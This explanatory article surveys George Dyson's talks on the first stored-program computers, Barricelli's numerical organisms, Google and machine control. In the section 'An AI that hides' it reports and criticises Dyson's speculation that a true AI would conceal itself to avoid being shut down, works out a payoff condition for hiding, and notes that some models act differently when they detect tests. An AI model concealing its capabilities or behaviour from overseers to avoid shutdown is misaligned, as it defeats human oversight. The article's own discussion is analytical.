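# George Dyson's talks and interviews on the digital universe and machine intelligence

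## The first computers and the first digital organisms: the talks of 2003 and 2004

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology. In talks and interviews since the early 2000s, he has argued that computer code evolves much as living things do and is slipping out of human control. His evidence is mostly historical, and much of it comes from one early computer in Princeton, New Jersey, and from a man who used it at night.

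Dyson grew up near the machine. His father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked at the Institute for Advanced Study, a centre for theoretical research where a small team of engineers had built it. Dyson told Kevin Kelly of Wired that the Institute was "a pretty boring place", in an interview excerpted in The Technium's *Filling Turing's Cathedral*. At sixteen he left for British Columbia, by his own account to get away from computers. He stayed about twenty years, designing kayaks, and lived in a treehouse for three of them. His first book, *Baidarka* (1986), is about the Aleutian kayak. He came back to computers with *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), then wrote *Project Orion* (2002), about a plan for an atomic spaceship. In 2002–03 he returned to the Institute as a visitor and went through its old files and logbooks. He found most of the material there for his talks of 2003 and 2004,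 and later for *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), whose title is a phrase he had first applied to Google. He published *Analogia* in 2020.

### The Institute machine

The mathematician John von Neumann started the computer project in late 1945, with Julian Bigelow as chief engineer, and the machine was running by 1951. *Von Neumann's computer* (2012), a Physics World review of Dyson's book, points out that the machine never had a name. Dyson calls it MANIAC, which was the name of a copy at Los Alamos.

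It was a stored-program computer, meaning that it kept its instructions in the same memory as its data. ENIAC, the big wartime calculator in Philadelphia, did not, so operators at first had to rewire a plugboard and set hundreds of switches by hand to give it a new job. Lokke (2007), in *Early Computing and Its Impact on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, describes von Neumann's 1945 draft report, which proposed writing the instructions as digits too. The processor fetches a string of digits from memory, carries it out as an instruction and fetches the next one. Because an instruction is now a number, a program can do arithmetic on it. Adding one to the instruction "add the number at address 7" turns it into "add the number at address 8", so a program can work through a list this way.

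The memory consisted of forty cathode-ray tubes, similar to those in old televisions. Each tube held a grid of 32 by 32 charged spots, and each spot stored one bit, a zero or a one. A "word" of 40 bits took one spot from every tube, always at the same row and column. In *An Artificially Created Universe*, an excerpt from *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson compares this to a desk clerk who gives forty guests similar room numbers on forty floors. Five bits select the row, since 2⁵ = 32, and five more select the column. That gives 1,024 addresses of 40 bits each, for a total of 40,960 bits, or 5 kilobytes. This grid, in which every string of bits has exact coordinates, is the address matrix. The machine could reach any word in it in 24 microseconds.

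Dyson often says that the stored program "broke the distinction between numbers that mean things and numbers that do things", because the rest of his argument depends on this point. A number that only means something, such as a temperature, sits in memory until a program uses it, while a number that does something can move, change and copy other numbers, including the ones that make up its own program. He thinks this makes it reasonable to talk about a "digital universe", his name for all stored and running code, and to ask what lives there.

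He also likens the effect to nuclear fission. An order and its address take up 20 bits and call up a word of 40, two for one, like the neutrons in a bomb. The comparison is loose, because the Institute machine carried out its orders one at a time and nothing in it multiplied the way neutrons do. The number of machines and the amount of code did multiply over decades, but people had to keep building the machines and copying the code.

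### The TED talk

Dyson's *The birth of the computer* (2003), given at the TED conference, begins with the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in 1945, and with von Neumann, who said after the bomb that he was working on something much more important, computers. Dyson then turns to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 treated logic as a form of arithmetic that needs only addition and subtraction. Leibniz showed in 1679 that addition was enough, and he imagined a machine in which marbles drop through gates into tracks. Dyson said that computers still do this, with electrons in place of marbles. Von Neumann "sort of reinvents the whole same thing" in 1945, drawing on Alan Turing's 1936 theory of a universal machine and with the electronics available to build one. Such a machine worked only if people spelled out its instructions in exhaustive detail.

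Dyson then turned to the Princeton machine, which he said other institutions had cloned at 15 places. He claimed, "All the computers now are copies of that machine."

This is wrong about who came first. Engineers at Manchester University ran a stored program on 21 June 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, classes their machine, the "Baby", as a test bed for a memory device, with no useful work to do. He considers EDSAC, which Cambridge completed in May 1949, the first usable stored-program computer. Even Manchester's claim depends on how "stored program" is defined. A converted ENIAC began running a complex program on 12 April 1948, according to The Chip Letter's *Modern Baby*, but it held that program on rotary dials, which a running program could not change.

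Dyson acknowledges in *Turing's Cathedral* that the Institute machine was not even the second or third computer, and claims only that its design was the most widely reproduced. His critics mostly agree with that claim. The Physics World reviewer accuses him of overselling the machine's priority, but still calls it probably the most influential design of its era, with well over a dozen clones and a strong influence on IBM's first mainframes. The reviewer also writes that without it "we would be in much the same place today". The common source was von Neumann's 1945 draft, which circulated widely before construction began in Princeton, and the Institute machine was the most copied design based on it.

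The funniest part of the talk comes from the engineers' logbooks. The machine had some 2,600 vacuum tubes and a memory that stray electrical disturbances could upset. One entry records two minutes of running time and ninety minutes of input and output. Another is an obituary for a mouse that climbed into a blower. A third reads "Code error, machine not guilty." The jokes reflect a real difficulty, because when a result was wrong, nobody could easily tell whether the hardware, the code or the operator was at fault.

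Most of those nights were spent on bomb calculations, about which Dyson made a second claim that needs correcting. He showed a picture of "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, of November 1952, and said that it "was designed on that machine". The Institute machine did do hydrogen bomb work, but the bomb's design drew on several computers, and the final yield calculations ran on a different one. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who helped write the code for those calculations and ran them on the night shift, says in *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015) that they ran on SEAC, a government computer in Washington with 3 kilobytes of memory, and predicted a yield of 7 megatons. The confusion is understandable, since Ford belonged to Project Matterhorn, a weapons group at Princeton University whose calculations the National Security Archive describes as essential to the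 test.

### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician and geneticist, used the computer after the people working on the bomb went home. On the night of 3 March 1953, he filled part of its memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards. He wanted to know whether evolution could begin among things that were not alive.

Barricelli doubted that copying, mutation and selection were enough. He had tried a rule under which each number copied itself and occasionally mutated. The fittest numbers took over, but they remained single numbers. He proposed symbiosis, in which simple elements can reproduce only in each other's company. If each gene has two possible states, an association of *n* genes has 2ⁿ, so ten genes allow 1,024 varieties. *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) gives the rules he used to force such associations.

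Picture a row of cells, each empty or holding a whole number. The next row down is the next generation.

1. A number *n* moves *n* cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative. By itself it only moves and does not multiply.
2. If the cell where it lands held a different number *m* in the previous generation, *n* also leaves a second copy, *m* cells from where it started. If that cell was occupied by a different number too, the step repeats.
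3. If two different numbers land in the same cell, both vanish from it. If two equal numbers land there, one stays.

Start with a 1 and a −1 side by side:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| Generation 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Generation 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The 1 in cell 3 moves right into cell 4. That cell held −1, so the 1 also leaves a copy in cell 2, one cell to the left of where it started. The −1 moves left into cell 3, which held 1, so it also leaves a copy in cell 5. In the next generation some copies land in the same cell, but they are equal, so nothing is lost and the original pair has become three pairs. A 1 alone would have drifted to the right for ever. If a 3 is two cells to the left of a 1, both land in the same cell and wipe each other out.

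To get mutations, Barricelli wrote new numbers into some of the cells that collisions had emptied. In one version of the rule, the size of the new number came from the distance between the nearest neighbours in the row above.

Stable patterns soon formed, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. Two of them could cross. For example, (9, −11, 1, −7) and (5, −11, 1, −3) produced (5, −11, 1, −7), which has parts from each parent. Some were parasites. One pattern of 1s and −2s fell apart alone but multiplied next to the (1, −1) pair above, which it gradually destroyed. When Barricelli deleted a large share of the numbers in about five neighbouring organisms, the remains together rebuilt the pattern within a few generations, though none of them could have done so alone.

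In the long runs, with 512 cells and more than 5,000 generations, one primitive pattern usually filled the whole row within a few hundred generations. Collisions then stopped, which also stopped mutation and evolution. Barricelli got past this by applying different mutation rules to different stretches of the row and by swapping segments between several rows running in parallel. He then saw the patterns improve. One from generation 5,000, placed beside its own ancestor from generation 1,800, wiped it out in fewer than thirty generations. But he admitted that he did not fully understand why the method worked and that it would probably fail under other combinations of rules.

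So the evolution was genuine, but it needed a good deal of intervention by Barricelli. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt the system on modern computers and again got dense, self-propagating patterns from scattered starting numbers. They note that Barricelli lacked the means to test properties such as self-repair rigorously, and they propose an experiment on robustness to damage but report no result. Dyson emphasizes crossing. He says in Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014) that Barricelli saw at once that "the important thing was recombination and sex". Barricelli reported that most of the new varieties able to spread came from crossing, not mutation.

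In the TED talk Dyson added that the numbers would stay numbers unless they had something to do. Barricelli thought so too, and later had competing patterns play Tac Tix, a simple game of taking counters, for the right to occupy a cell. The strategies improved over the generations. Ashford and colleagues describe this as probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation.

Near the end of the talk, Dyson described a box that an archivist had nearly lost. It held Barricelli's universe on punched cards, along with a note from the engineers that read, "There must be something about this code that you haven't explained yet." Dyson asked whether anyone should run the cards again and let the organisms loose on the Internet. He said his laptop was ten billion times the size of the memory they had originally occupied. That would be about 50 terabytes, roughly a thousand times what a laptop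 of 2003 could store. This would pose no danger, because the organisms exist only inside a program that applies Barricelli's rules to a row of cells, and they have no means of reaching anything outside it. Others have since run versions of his universe from the published rules. The media scholar Alexander Galloway turned one into coloured pictures.

### Copying and living

On stage, Dyson asked where the line runs between lifelike code and living code, and he left the question open. He said that Barricelli went out of his way not to claim a new kind of life, but a little later he said that Barricelli had foreseen one, "and that's what's happening!"

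Barricelli was more careful, writing that his numerical organisms were "not living, not in the sense commonly attributed to this term". He didn't consider them models of life either. He thought that they and life on Earth both belonged to a wider class of self-reproducing structures made of smaller self-reproducing parts. To him, it made no sense to ask whether the numbers were alive until somebody defined the word. Galloway goes further in *Creative Evolution*, saying that Barricelli considered them true organisms.

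Barricelli's organisms differ from living cells in at least one way, however. A cell contains the machinery that copies it, and a mutation can improve or wreck that machinery. Barricelli's numbers set the distance a copy travelled, but a fixed program that he had written, and that mutations could not change, did the copying. His organisms were therefore mostly data, despite Dyson's talk of numbers that do things.

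Later experiments narrow the gap. Ashford and colleagues discuss 2024 work by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, in which random programs in a minimal programming language interacted until some began to replicate. Nobody had written a replicator or set a measure of fitness, and the replicating programs copied their own copying instructions. The programs still depended on a fixed interpreter that ran them from outside and on electricity that people paid for.

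Dyson's broader argument doesn't depend on the answer to this question. He told Wired in 2012 that digital organisms are "not necessarily any more alive than a phone book"; they are strings of code that replicate and evolve (the passage survives in a forum post called *Awesome interview*). By that definition, code qualifies if it is copied with changes and some versions spread at the expense of others. Ordinary software easily meets both conditions. But in 2003, people copied most of it and chose which versions spread, which makes it look more like a crop than a wild species.

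### The 2004 seminar

Dyson took up that dependence in January 2004 at a San Francisco seminar of the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Dyson (2004) went through the Princeton logbooks again and drew a lesson he had only hinted at before. The code was small and sound at the start, while the hardware kept failing, but by the end the hardware was reliable and most of the problems were in the code, which kept growing.

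According to the foundation's summary, Dyson then said that computation was still parasitic on people but was probably becoming part of life itself, as one more system of genetics. On this view, evolution is already a huge parallel computation, and code is joining it. He borrowed from von Neumann's game theory the point that coalitions matter most, and ended by including people in the coalition. He said they are joining a "great collective organism" that will experience time quite differently from the way they do.

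Barricelli's experiments show what such a claim would need. His parasites reproduced only where a host was present, and they often killed the host and then starved. His symbionts needed each other. In 2004 code could not spread without people to build, power and program the machines, so "parasitic" fits at least code's side of the relationship. It is harder to establish that people needed code in the same way. They had lived without computers for nearly all of their history, and although firms and governments had come to rely on them, relying on a tool is a weaker tie than being unable to reproduce without it. Dyson offered no measure of when reliance becomes that kind of need, and he did not say how anyone inside the collective organism could tell that it had formed.

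## What he said about Google, from the 2005 visit to 2019

In October 2005, engineers at Google invited Dyson to give a talk on the origins of von Neumann's computer project, then sixty years old. He came away believing that the company was building an artificial intelligence. Google remained one of his main examples for the next fourteen years, as he shifted from asking what machines might become to asking who controls them.

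### The visit and the cathedral

Google was seven years old and had begun scanning library books, and a group of publishers was suing it. *Virtually brought to book* in Times Higher Education reported that Google's stated aim for the scanning was "a comprehensive, searchable card catalogue of all books". But after the talk, one of Dyson's hosts told him that Google was scanning the books "to be read by an AI", not by people.

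In *Turing's Cathedral*, an essay that appeared on the website Edge about a week later, Dyson (2005) compared visiting Google to entering a 14th-century cathedral in the 12th century, while people were still building it. He wrote that everyone was carving one stone or another, and some invisible architect was making the pieces fit.

Dyson's image of Google as a cathedral goes back to Turing's image of mansions for souls. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) went through a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. The theological objection was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and God has given souls to people but not to machines, so no machine can think. Turing replied that this put a limit on God's power. He argued that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp that power than parents do when they have children. Both would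 only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing was arguing on his opponents' terms, and he added that theological arguments did not impress him much. Even Bringsjord (2010), who defends the theological objection in *God, souls, and Turing*, says that Turing thought it "positively anemic". Dyson took Turing's line more solemnly, writing that Google was "Turing's cathedral, awaiting its soul", though he added, "We hope."

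He explained why he changed the mansion to a cathedral in Big Think's *Alan Turing's Answer to the Critics of the Future*. An engineer had shown him around Google in detail, and he found it too big to be a mansion. He also said that a cathedral is the work of thousands of anonymous people, so nobody can say who made it. The same is true of most large engineering projects, but it is no reason to expect one to acquire a soul or a mind.

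Dyson's accounts of when he first visited Google differ. In 2012 he told Kelly, in Wired's *Q&A*, that he went "right about the time it went public", which was August 2004. The essay, the Big Think interview and an interview with his publisher, Penguin Random House, all point to 2005. The essay is the best evidence, since he wrote it at the time. It also quotes a friend who had been there "just before the IPO", so Dyson may have confused his friend's visit with his own, or made an earlier visit himself.

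The host's remark spread quickly. Boing Boing (2005) relayed a ZDNet report that someone had asked a Google director, Jeff Levick, about it at a conference that November, and that Levick had been non-committal. The remark has an ordinary explanation. To make a book searchable, software has to recognise the letters, list the words and record where each one occurs, and an engineer might well call that reading. Dyson did not name the host or give further details, so the remark shows little more than how one employee thought about the work.

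Even so, it has aged well. *The Future of Search*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2025), explains that today's language models learn by predicting the next word in huge bodies of text, most of it scraped from the internet. People wrote nearly all of that text for other people to read.

### Finding things by what they contain

Dyson had a technical reason for seeing the start of an AI in a search engine. An ordinary computer instruction names an exact place in the memory grid, or address matrix. Dyson paraphrases such an instruction as "DO THIS with what you find HERE and go THERE with the result." If one bit is in the wrong place, the whole process can stop.

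Molecules in a cell have no such addresses. A ribosome, which builds proteins, takes the next amino acid of the right shape that drifts by, rather than fetching one from a numbered location. Dyson's version of this instruction is "DO THIS with the next copy of THAT which comes along." The method works despite disorder, because any copy will do and its arrival time doesn't matter much. He calls this template-based addressing, which means finding an item by matching its contents rather than specifying its location.

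A search engine does something similar with web pages. Its index lists the pages on which each word occurs. If "Aleutian" occurs on pages 3, 8 and 20, and "kayak" on pages 8, 11 and 20, a search for both words returns pages 8 and 20. The person searching never needs to know those numbers. Google then ranks the results, originally with the PageRank algorithm. As MacKenzie describes it, a page ranks high if many pages link to it, especially pages that rank high themselves.

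The idea predated Google. Bigelow, the Institute machine's chief engineer, was already writing in 1965 about retrieving data from memory without giving its coordinate, and some network routers had special hardware that did this. Google made it common by adding a layer on top of the old grid of exact addresses, which Dyson acknowledged is still there.

He did not think search alone was a revolution on the scale of the stored program. He thought a revolution on that scale would come when code began to use the map, finding other code by its content and then "doing things with the results". He expected this to start with simple objects, about as complex as the molecules that carry amino acids around a cell.

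Dyson also divided problems into those a computer can solve, those no procedure can solve, and those a computer could solve if someone could state them precisely. He thought people do most of their living and thinking in the third group. For example, it is easier to draw something that looks like a cat than to say what makes a drawing look like one. A child scribbles until a cat appears, so the answer comes before the question. He argued that Google works so well because it has already collected the answers and only has to match them to people's questions.

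Dyson took this further in his short story *Engineers' Dreams* (2008), about an old radar engineer who comes out of retirement to balance the load between Google's data centres. The engineer notices that the system moves data around, so that items people often search for together end up physically close together. He concludes that it is better to collect the answers first and find the questions later, and he wonders, "Are we searching Google, or is Google searching us?" Dyson says that the story's historical quotations are real.

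A month after the visit, Dyson showed in *The Universal Library* (2005) why collecting answers isn't enough. He retold a 1901 story by Kurd Lasswitz about a library of every possible book. With 100 symbols and a million characters per volume, it would hold 100^1,000,000 volumes, or 10^2,000,000. The library would contain every true answer, but identifying one volume by number would take about two million digits, two for every character in the book, so giving the number is as much work as writing the book. Dyson concluded that the world still needs authors. The same reasoning explains Google's success better than the size of its collection does. People had written the pages it indexed because they had something to say, and had linked to the ones they found useful, so most of the selecting had been done before Google arrived.

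Later developments support much of this argument. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It relates all the words in a sentence to each other directly, however far apart they are. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", it can connect "it" with "animal" although "street" is closer. This is a kind of template-based addressing, because the model relies largely on what the words are and not only on where they are. People can also ask vaguer questions than they could in 2005. Google's chief executive said in October 2026 that queries in its AI search mode are about three times as long as ordinary ones, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

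Code now acts on search results too, as Dyson expected. He described a swarm of simple objects growing on top of the index, but companies instead made this possible by deliberately training very large models, at great expense.

### Advertising

In the Edge interview *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, Dyson (2012) said the most powerful algorithm loose on Earth was "probably the AdWords algorithm", Google's system for selling advertisements next to search results. Advertisers bid for words, and when somebody searches for one of those words, the system picks which advertisements to show. This system also works by matching, so an advertiser can reach a buyer without knowing who or where the buyer is.

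Dyson said that the title had once belonged to Monte Carlo, the method that bomb designers used on the Institute machine. They could not follow every neutron in an explosion, so they followed a random sample and estimated the rest. He considered AdWords a Monte Carlo process too, because it samples everything people might search for and puts a price on it. The likeness is weak because people search for reasons of their own, not at random as in Monte Carlo sampling, and Google does not need to estimate the searches on its own site, since it receives all of them.

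His claims about money were better supported. He said that the first computers were driven by bomb design and code-breaking, but that advertising drives today's. He credited the novelist Samuel Butler with foreseeing this in a 1901 draft. Dyson didn't say how to measure an algorithm's power, but by income AdWords was a strong candidate for the most powerful. According to MacKenzie, search advertising brought in nearly $200 billion in 2024. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $63.35 billion for "Google Search and other" in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

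### An AI that hides

At the end of the 2005 essay, Dyson asked how anyone would know that a true AI existed. He did not expect an announcement, because that "might spark a movement to pull the plug". The possible signs he listed were unusual accumulations of wealth, an endless demand for information, storage and processing time, and an effort by the AI to secure its own power supply. The sign he trusted most was a circle of cheerful, well-fed people around the machine, in gentle contact with it and benefiting from it.

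This was partly a joke about Google, with its toys and free food. The friend who had visited before the company went public found it so cosy that he suspected evil in the dark corners. But Dyson was serious about the danger of useful machines. He ended with a line from the novelist Simon Ings, in which machines take over so usefully that "only a fool or a prophet would have dared complain." He still held this view twenty years later, when *George Dyson on AI* (Malik, 2025) reported that he worried less about an apocalypse than about people gradually handing over their judgement and curiosity to helpful AI.

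A listener's notes on one of Dyson's talks, *George Dyson on Turing's Cathederal (ETech 2005)*, record a milder version, in which people think they are building search engines and realise only later that the engines have become intelligent, though the engines do not hide it. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) put it more strongly: "Real artificial intelligence will be intelligent enough to not reveal itself." He added that things would go better if people had faith instead of proof.

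He gave a reason in a 2019 talk, *AI That Evolves in the Wild*. At a meeting on von Neumann's game theory in 2003, the centennial of von Neumann's birth, a Scottish mathematician presented a proof that if there is a God, the payoff is higher when God stays hidden, whatever God values. Dyson thought that AI was in "exactly the same situation". He wanted to reverse the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and count a machine as intelligent if it knows better than to show its intelligence.

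The art historian Caroline Jones asked Dyson whether he meant that people should trust AI to organise itself for their good. He said no, and explained that he had used "faith" to mean believing that AI exists without waiting for proof. When she suggested "faith without worship", he agreed and said he was "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener". Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Dyson said Wiener had warned against handing such systems over to corporations.

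That answer clarifies the word "faith" but makes the advice odder. Someone who suspects a hidden machine has good reason to want proof of it, and any benefit from not having proof may go only to the machine.

The game theory does not carry over easily from God to a machine either, because a God who needs no electricity might face a different choice. Dyson did not give the proof's steps, but a simple calculation shows what a machine would have to weigh. Suppose that revealing itself would bring the machine a benefit B, such as more chips and electricity, but that people would then switch it off with probability p, at a loss to the machine of L. Hiding is the better choice only if pL is greater than B. If the risk of shutdown is small and the benefit is large, the machine should reveal itself.

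In 2005 Dyson called his idea of a hidden AI "a non-testable hypothesis, for now". Silence cannot support the idea. If a hidden AI would certainly stay silent, silence is equally likely with or without one, so it should not change the odds that one exists. If a hidden AI might sometimes give itself away, each year of silence should lower those odds a little. Dyson's other signs don't support the idea either, because any successful internet company makes a lot of money and needs data, storage and power.

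Since then, companies have publicized their AI heavily. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In November 2026, Google offered its strongest model to paying users of Search, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*. Days later, it brought another model to Search worldwide, as Stein (2026) reports in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. The company says its Gemini app has a billion users. Being known has brought these systems investment and more computing power, so B has been large.

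In the 2019 talk, Dyson said that he was not interested in "domesticated AI", the kind that people sell, but in wild AI, which evolves without anyone planning it. Under that definition, no product launch can count as evidence against wild AI. Researchers have since found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so people can at least study concealment in known AI systems.

### The map that controls the traffic

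In *Childhood's End*, published on 1 January 2019, Dyson (2019) turned from hidden minds to a kind of control that needs no mind. He took the title from Arthur C. Clarke's novel about kindly alien Overlords. In the early days, he wrote, programmers controlled the machines because they wrote the instructions. Then machines began giving instructions to other machines. Now, he argued, computers give instructions to people, and it is hard to find anyone in control.

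He gave three examples. A search engine starts as a model of human knowledge, but once everyone relies on it, it is "no longer a model of human knowledge, it is human knowledge", and it begins to steer what people think. A social network starts as a map of who knows whom and becomes the place where people make and keep those ties. If enough drivers follow a live traffic map, the map controls the traffic, "with no central model except the traffic itself". Dyson had raised this last idea in a 2011 interview, excerpted in *Interview with George Dyson* (Son, 2011), when he wondered whether people with an iPhone ask it for directions or take orders from it.

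Dyson wrote, "No one is at the controls." He was describing control with no controller, which is a stranger idea than the one the website Mysterious Universe attributed to him, that people might already be under the control of AI.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,500 drivers go to work each morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 + a/100 minutes, where a is the number of drivers on it, and road B takes 15 + b/100. An app shows everyone the current times. If all 1,500 took road A, they would need 25 minutes, while road B would take 15, so some would switch. They stop switching when the times are equal:

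10 + a/100 = 15 + (1,500 − a)/100

This gives a = 1,000 and b = 500, and both roads take 20 minutes. Dyson is right so far, because nobody chose that split. The app contains no plan for the town, and every driver only wants to get to work.

Now suppose the operator adds 5 minutes to the time the app shows for road A, perhaps because residents there have complained. Drivers switch roads until the displayed times are equal, and the split becomes 750 and 750. The table shows this case and a smaller adjustment.

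| Minutes added to road A's displayed time | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | True time on A | True time on B | Average true time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 875 | 625 | 18.75 | 21.25 | 19.79 |
| 5 | 750 | 750 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 |

Adding 5 minutes leaves the average trip as long as before, but people on road A now save 2.5 minutes and people on road B lose 2.5. Adding 2.5 minutes gives the shortest average of any split. The operator still directs no cars, and the drivers still settle among themselves how many take each road. But whoever sets the rule decides which road gets the traffic and who waits, at least until drivers notice that the displayed times are wrong.

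Simulations of real cities support both parts of this claim. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following these routes from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. In heavy traffic, cars used up to 14% fewer stretches of road when everyone followed the routes than when nobody did. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on major roads rose from about 18% to 36%. The services appear to pick a good route for each driver separately, which causes the crowding. The researchers used typical traffic conditions, not live ones, so they did not test the live feedback in Dyson's claim.

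Emissions also depended on the navigation service. In Rome, widespread use of Bing Maps raised them by as much as 9.1% compared with no navigation, while TomTom's fastest-route setting raised them by only about 0.5%. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in four other cities in which planners changed the routing goal. Routes chosen for scenery were more complicated and possibly more dangerous, while routes chosen for safety drew traffic away from areas with more crime or accidents.

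The search engine is a harder case for Dyson, because more people intervene in it. Google's engineers change the ranking, and used to hold a "Look for Porn Day" before each new version of the index to catch sites that had cheated their way into the results. Its managers pay to make it the default search engine on other companies' devices, and a court estimated that Google paid Apple around $20 billion for this in 2022. In August 2024 that court ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist in general search, and it later ordered the company to share search data with rivals. Google was appealing when MacKenzie wrote.

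Dyson partly concedes the point in the same essay, where he writes that the new gatekeepers "rule a growing sector of the world" by controlling the flow of information. The two views are consistent if "no one is at the controls" means only that nobody plans the combined result of billions of searches or car journeys. It cannot also mean that nobody has power over these systems, because a judge in Washington changed the terms on which Google runs its search engine.

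## Digital time and code that cannot be supervised: the talks and interviews of 2012 and 2013

Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* came out in early 2012. In the talks and interviews around it, years before he wrote that no one was at the controls, he explained why he thought control would be hard to keep. He argued that computers work on a time scale people cannot follow, and that nobody can supervise all programs because nobody can tell in advance what every program will do.

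### Five problems on one machine

In *No Time Is There*, a Long Now Foundation seminar in San Francisco, Dyson (2013) listed five problems that scientists ran on the Institute machine between 1951 and 1957. A neutron in an exploding bomb lasts billionths of a second. Shock waves take seconds, weather takes days, biological evolution takes centuries, and stars and galaxies change over billions of years. He said these timescales span 26 orders of magnitude.

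One machine could handle such different problems because the length of a time step is just another number in the calculation. A typical simulation works out each new state from the one before:

new value = old value + rate of change × Δt

The time step Δt might be a billionth of a second when simulating a bomb and a million years when simulating a star. Either way, the machine does one multiplication and one addition, which take it the same amount of time. Barricelli's evolving numbers had no Δt and advanced by generations.

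Dyson noticed that human life falls in the middle of this range and said he still hadn't worked out why. On a scale where each mark is ten times the one before, the midpoint between a billionth of a second and the age of the solar system is a little over three hours. But in Altena's *The Dark Digital Universe*, an interview recorded at the Sonic Acts festival in 2012, Dyson gave the bomb's timescale as millionths of a second, which moves the midpoint to more than four days. There may be nothing to explain, since scientists wanted a computer for things too fast to watch and things too slow to live through, and human time was bound to lie between them.

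### Order and clock time

The seminar took its title from Bigelow, who told Dyson in 1999, "Sequence is different from time. No time is there." Bigelow's machine was not timed by a clock, and the engineers could run it faster or slower without changing the answers, because only the order of the steps mattered. A program that doubles 5 and then adds 3 gets 13, while one that adds 3 first and then doubles gets 16, however long it waits between the steps.

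Dyson also admired computer designer Danny Hillis's 1982 remark that memory locations are "just wires turned sideways in time". A memory location carries a bit from one moment to a later one, as a wire carries it from one place to another.

According to Brand's (2013) summary of the seminar for the foundation, Dyson concluded that the absence of time is why the digital world keeps accelerating relative to ours, and why our world would seem to slow down if seen from inside a computer. Dyson had told Altena much the same, adding that a computer's clock "isn't a clock" because it only keeps the steps in order. To illustrate the slowing, if someone types five letters a second, the Institute machine, at about 8,000 cycles a second, runs about 1,600 cycles between one letter and the next. The faster of the two computers in Dyson's example, at 2.4 billion cycles a second, runs 480 million.

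Dyson was right about the order of steps, but clocks matter more than he allowed. Nearly all modern processors run on a steady beat set by a vibrating quartz crystal. Between beats, signals pass through the transistors and settle, and at each beat the processor stores the results. If the beats come too fast, the signals don't have time to settle and the results are wrong. Dyson had made a similar point in his 2005 essay on Google, where he wrote that everything in a digital computer depends on "WHEN" being exactly defined, and that living cells are sturdier partly because they have "no unforgiving central clock".

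The absence of time explains why engineers can speed up a machine without changing its answers, but it doesn't explain the acceleration. Long division on paper is also a sequence with no time in it, and people do it no faster than they did in 1951. Computers sped up because engineers made transistors smaller and faster and ran more of them in parallel, and because customers paid for the results.

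Dyson told Altena that machines became twice as fast every year. His own figures are inconsistent with this, at least for clock speed. In 2005 he said that current machines ran at more than a billion cycles a second, and his examples in 2012 ran at 1.2 and 2.4 billion. Doubling every year would have made machines 128 times as fast over those seven years. By 2012 most of the improvement came from extra circuits working in parallel.

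### The flash crash

Dyson's example of events too fast for people to see was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then recovered. In his 2012 interview on Edge, he said that large amounts of money had disappeared in milliseconds and come back, and that most people still didn't know what had happened. He also said that a trader who stepped out for coffee might have missed it.

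Single trades took milliseconds, but the plunge and recovery took about half an hour, so the cup of coffee is the more accurate comparison. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced the fall to a large automated sell order placed when investors were already nervous. Dyson suspected that money had vanished because the computers moving it in microseconds no longer had matching information about where it was. That can happen when computers keep separate records, but share prices can fall without it. If a share last sold for $40 and the next buyer will pay only $30, its owner is $10 poorer although no money has gone missing.

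Dyson was still right that nobody could follow the trades as they happened. He praised *Money and Speed*, a Dutch documentary on computer-driven markets. Its makers had interviewed Eric Hunsader, who had captured the trading data on a much finer time scale. His records showed activity too fast for ordinary trading programs to observe, so events that are too fast to watch can still leave evidence.

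Some of them can even be stopped. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. People had written the rule beforehand, so a computer could apply it without waiting for anyone. Dyson thought the quick recovery was the real miracle.

### How fast the digital universe grew

According to Dyson, the whole world had 53 kilobytes of high-speed memory in 1953. In 2012 he said that the digital universe was growing by 5 trillion bits a second, more than 11 million times the 1953 total. He told Kelly that it was "way, way, way more than doubling in scale every year".

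His figures for new transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of, offer a way to check this.

| Year | Where he gave the figure | Transistors added per second | Growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Dyson, essay on Google | Over 10 billion | |
| 2012 | Kelly, Wired interview | 2 trillion | About 2.1-fold |
| 2013 | Dyson, Long Now seminar | 5 to 6 trillion | 2.5- to 3-fold |
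| 2019 | Dyson, talk on wild AI | 30 trillion | About 1.3-fold |

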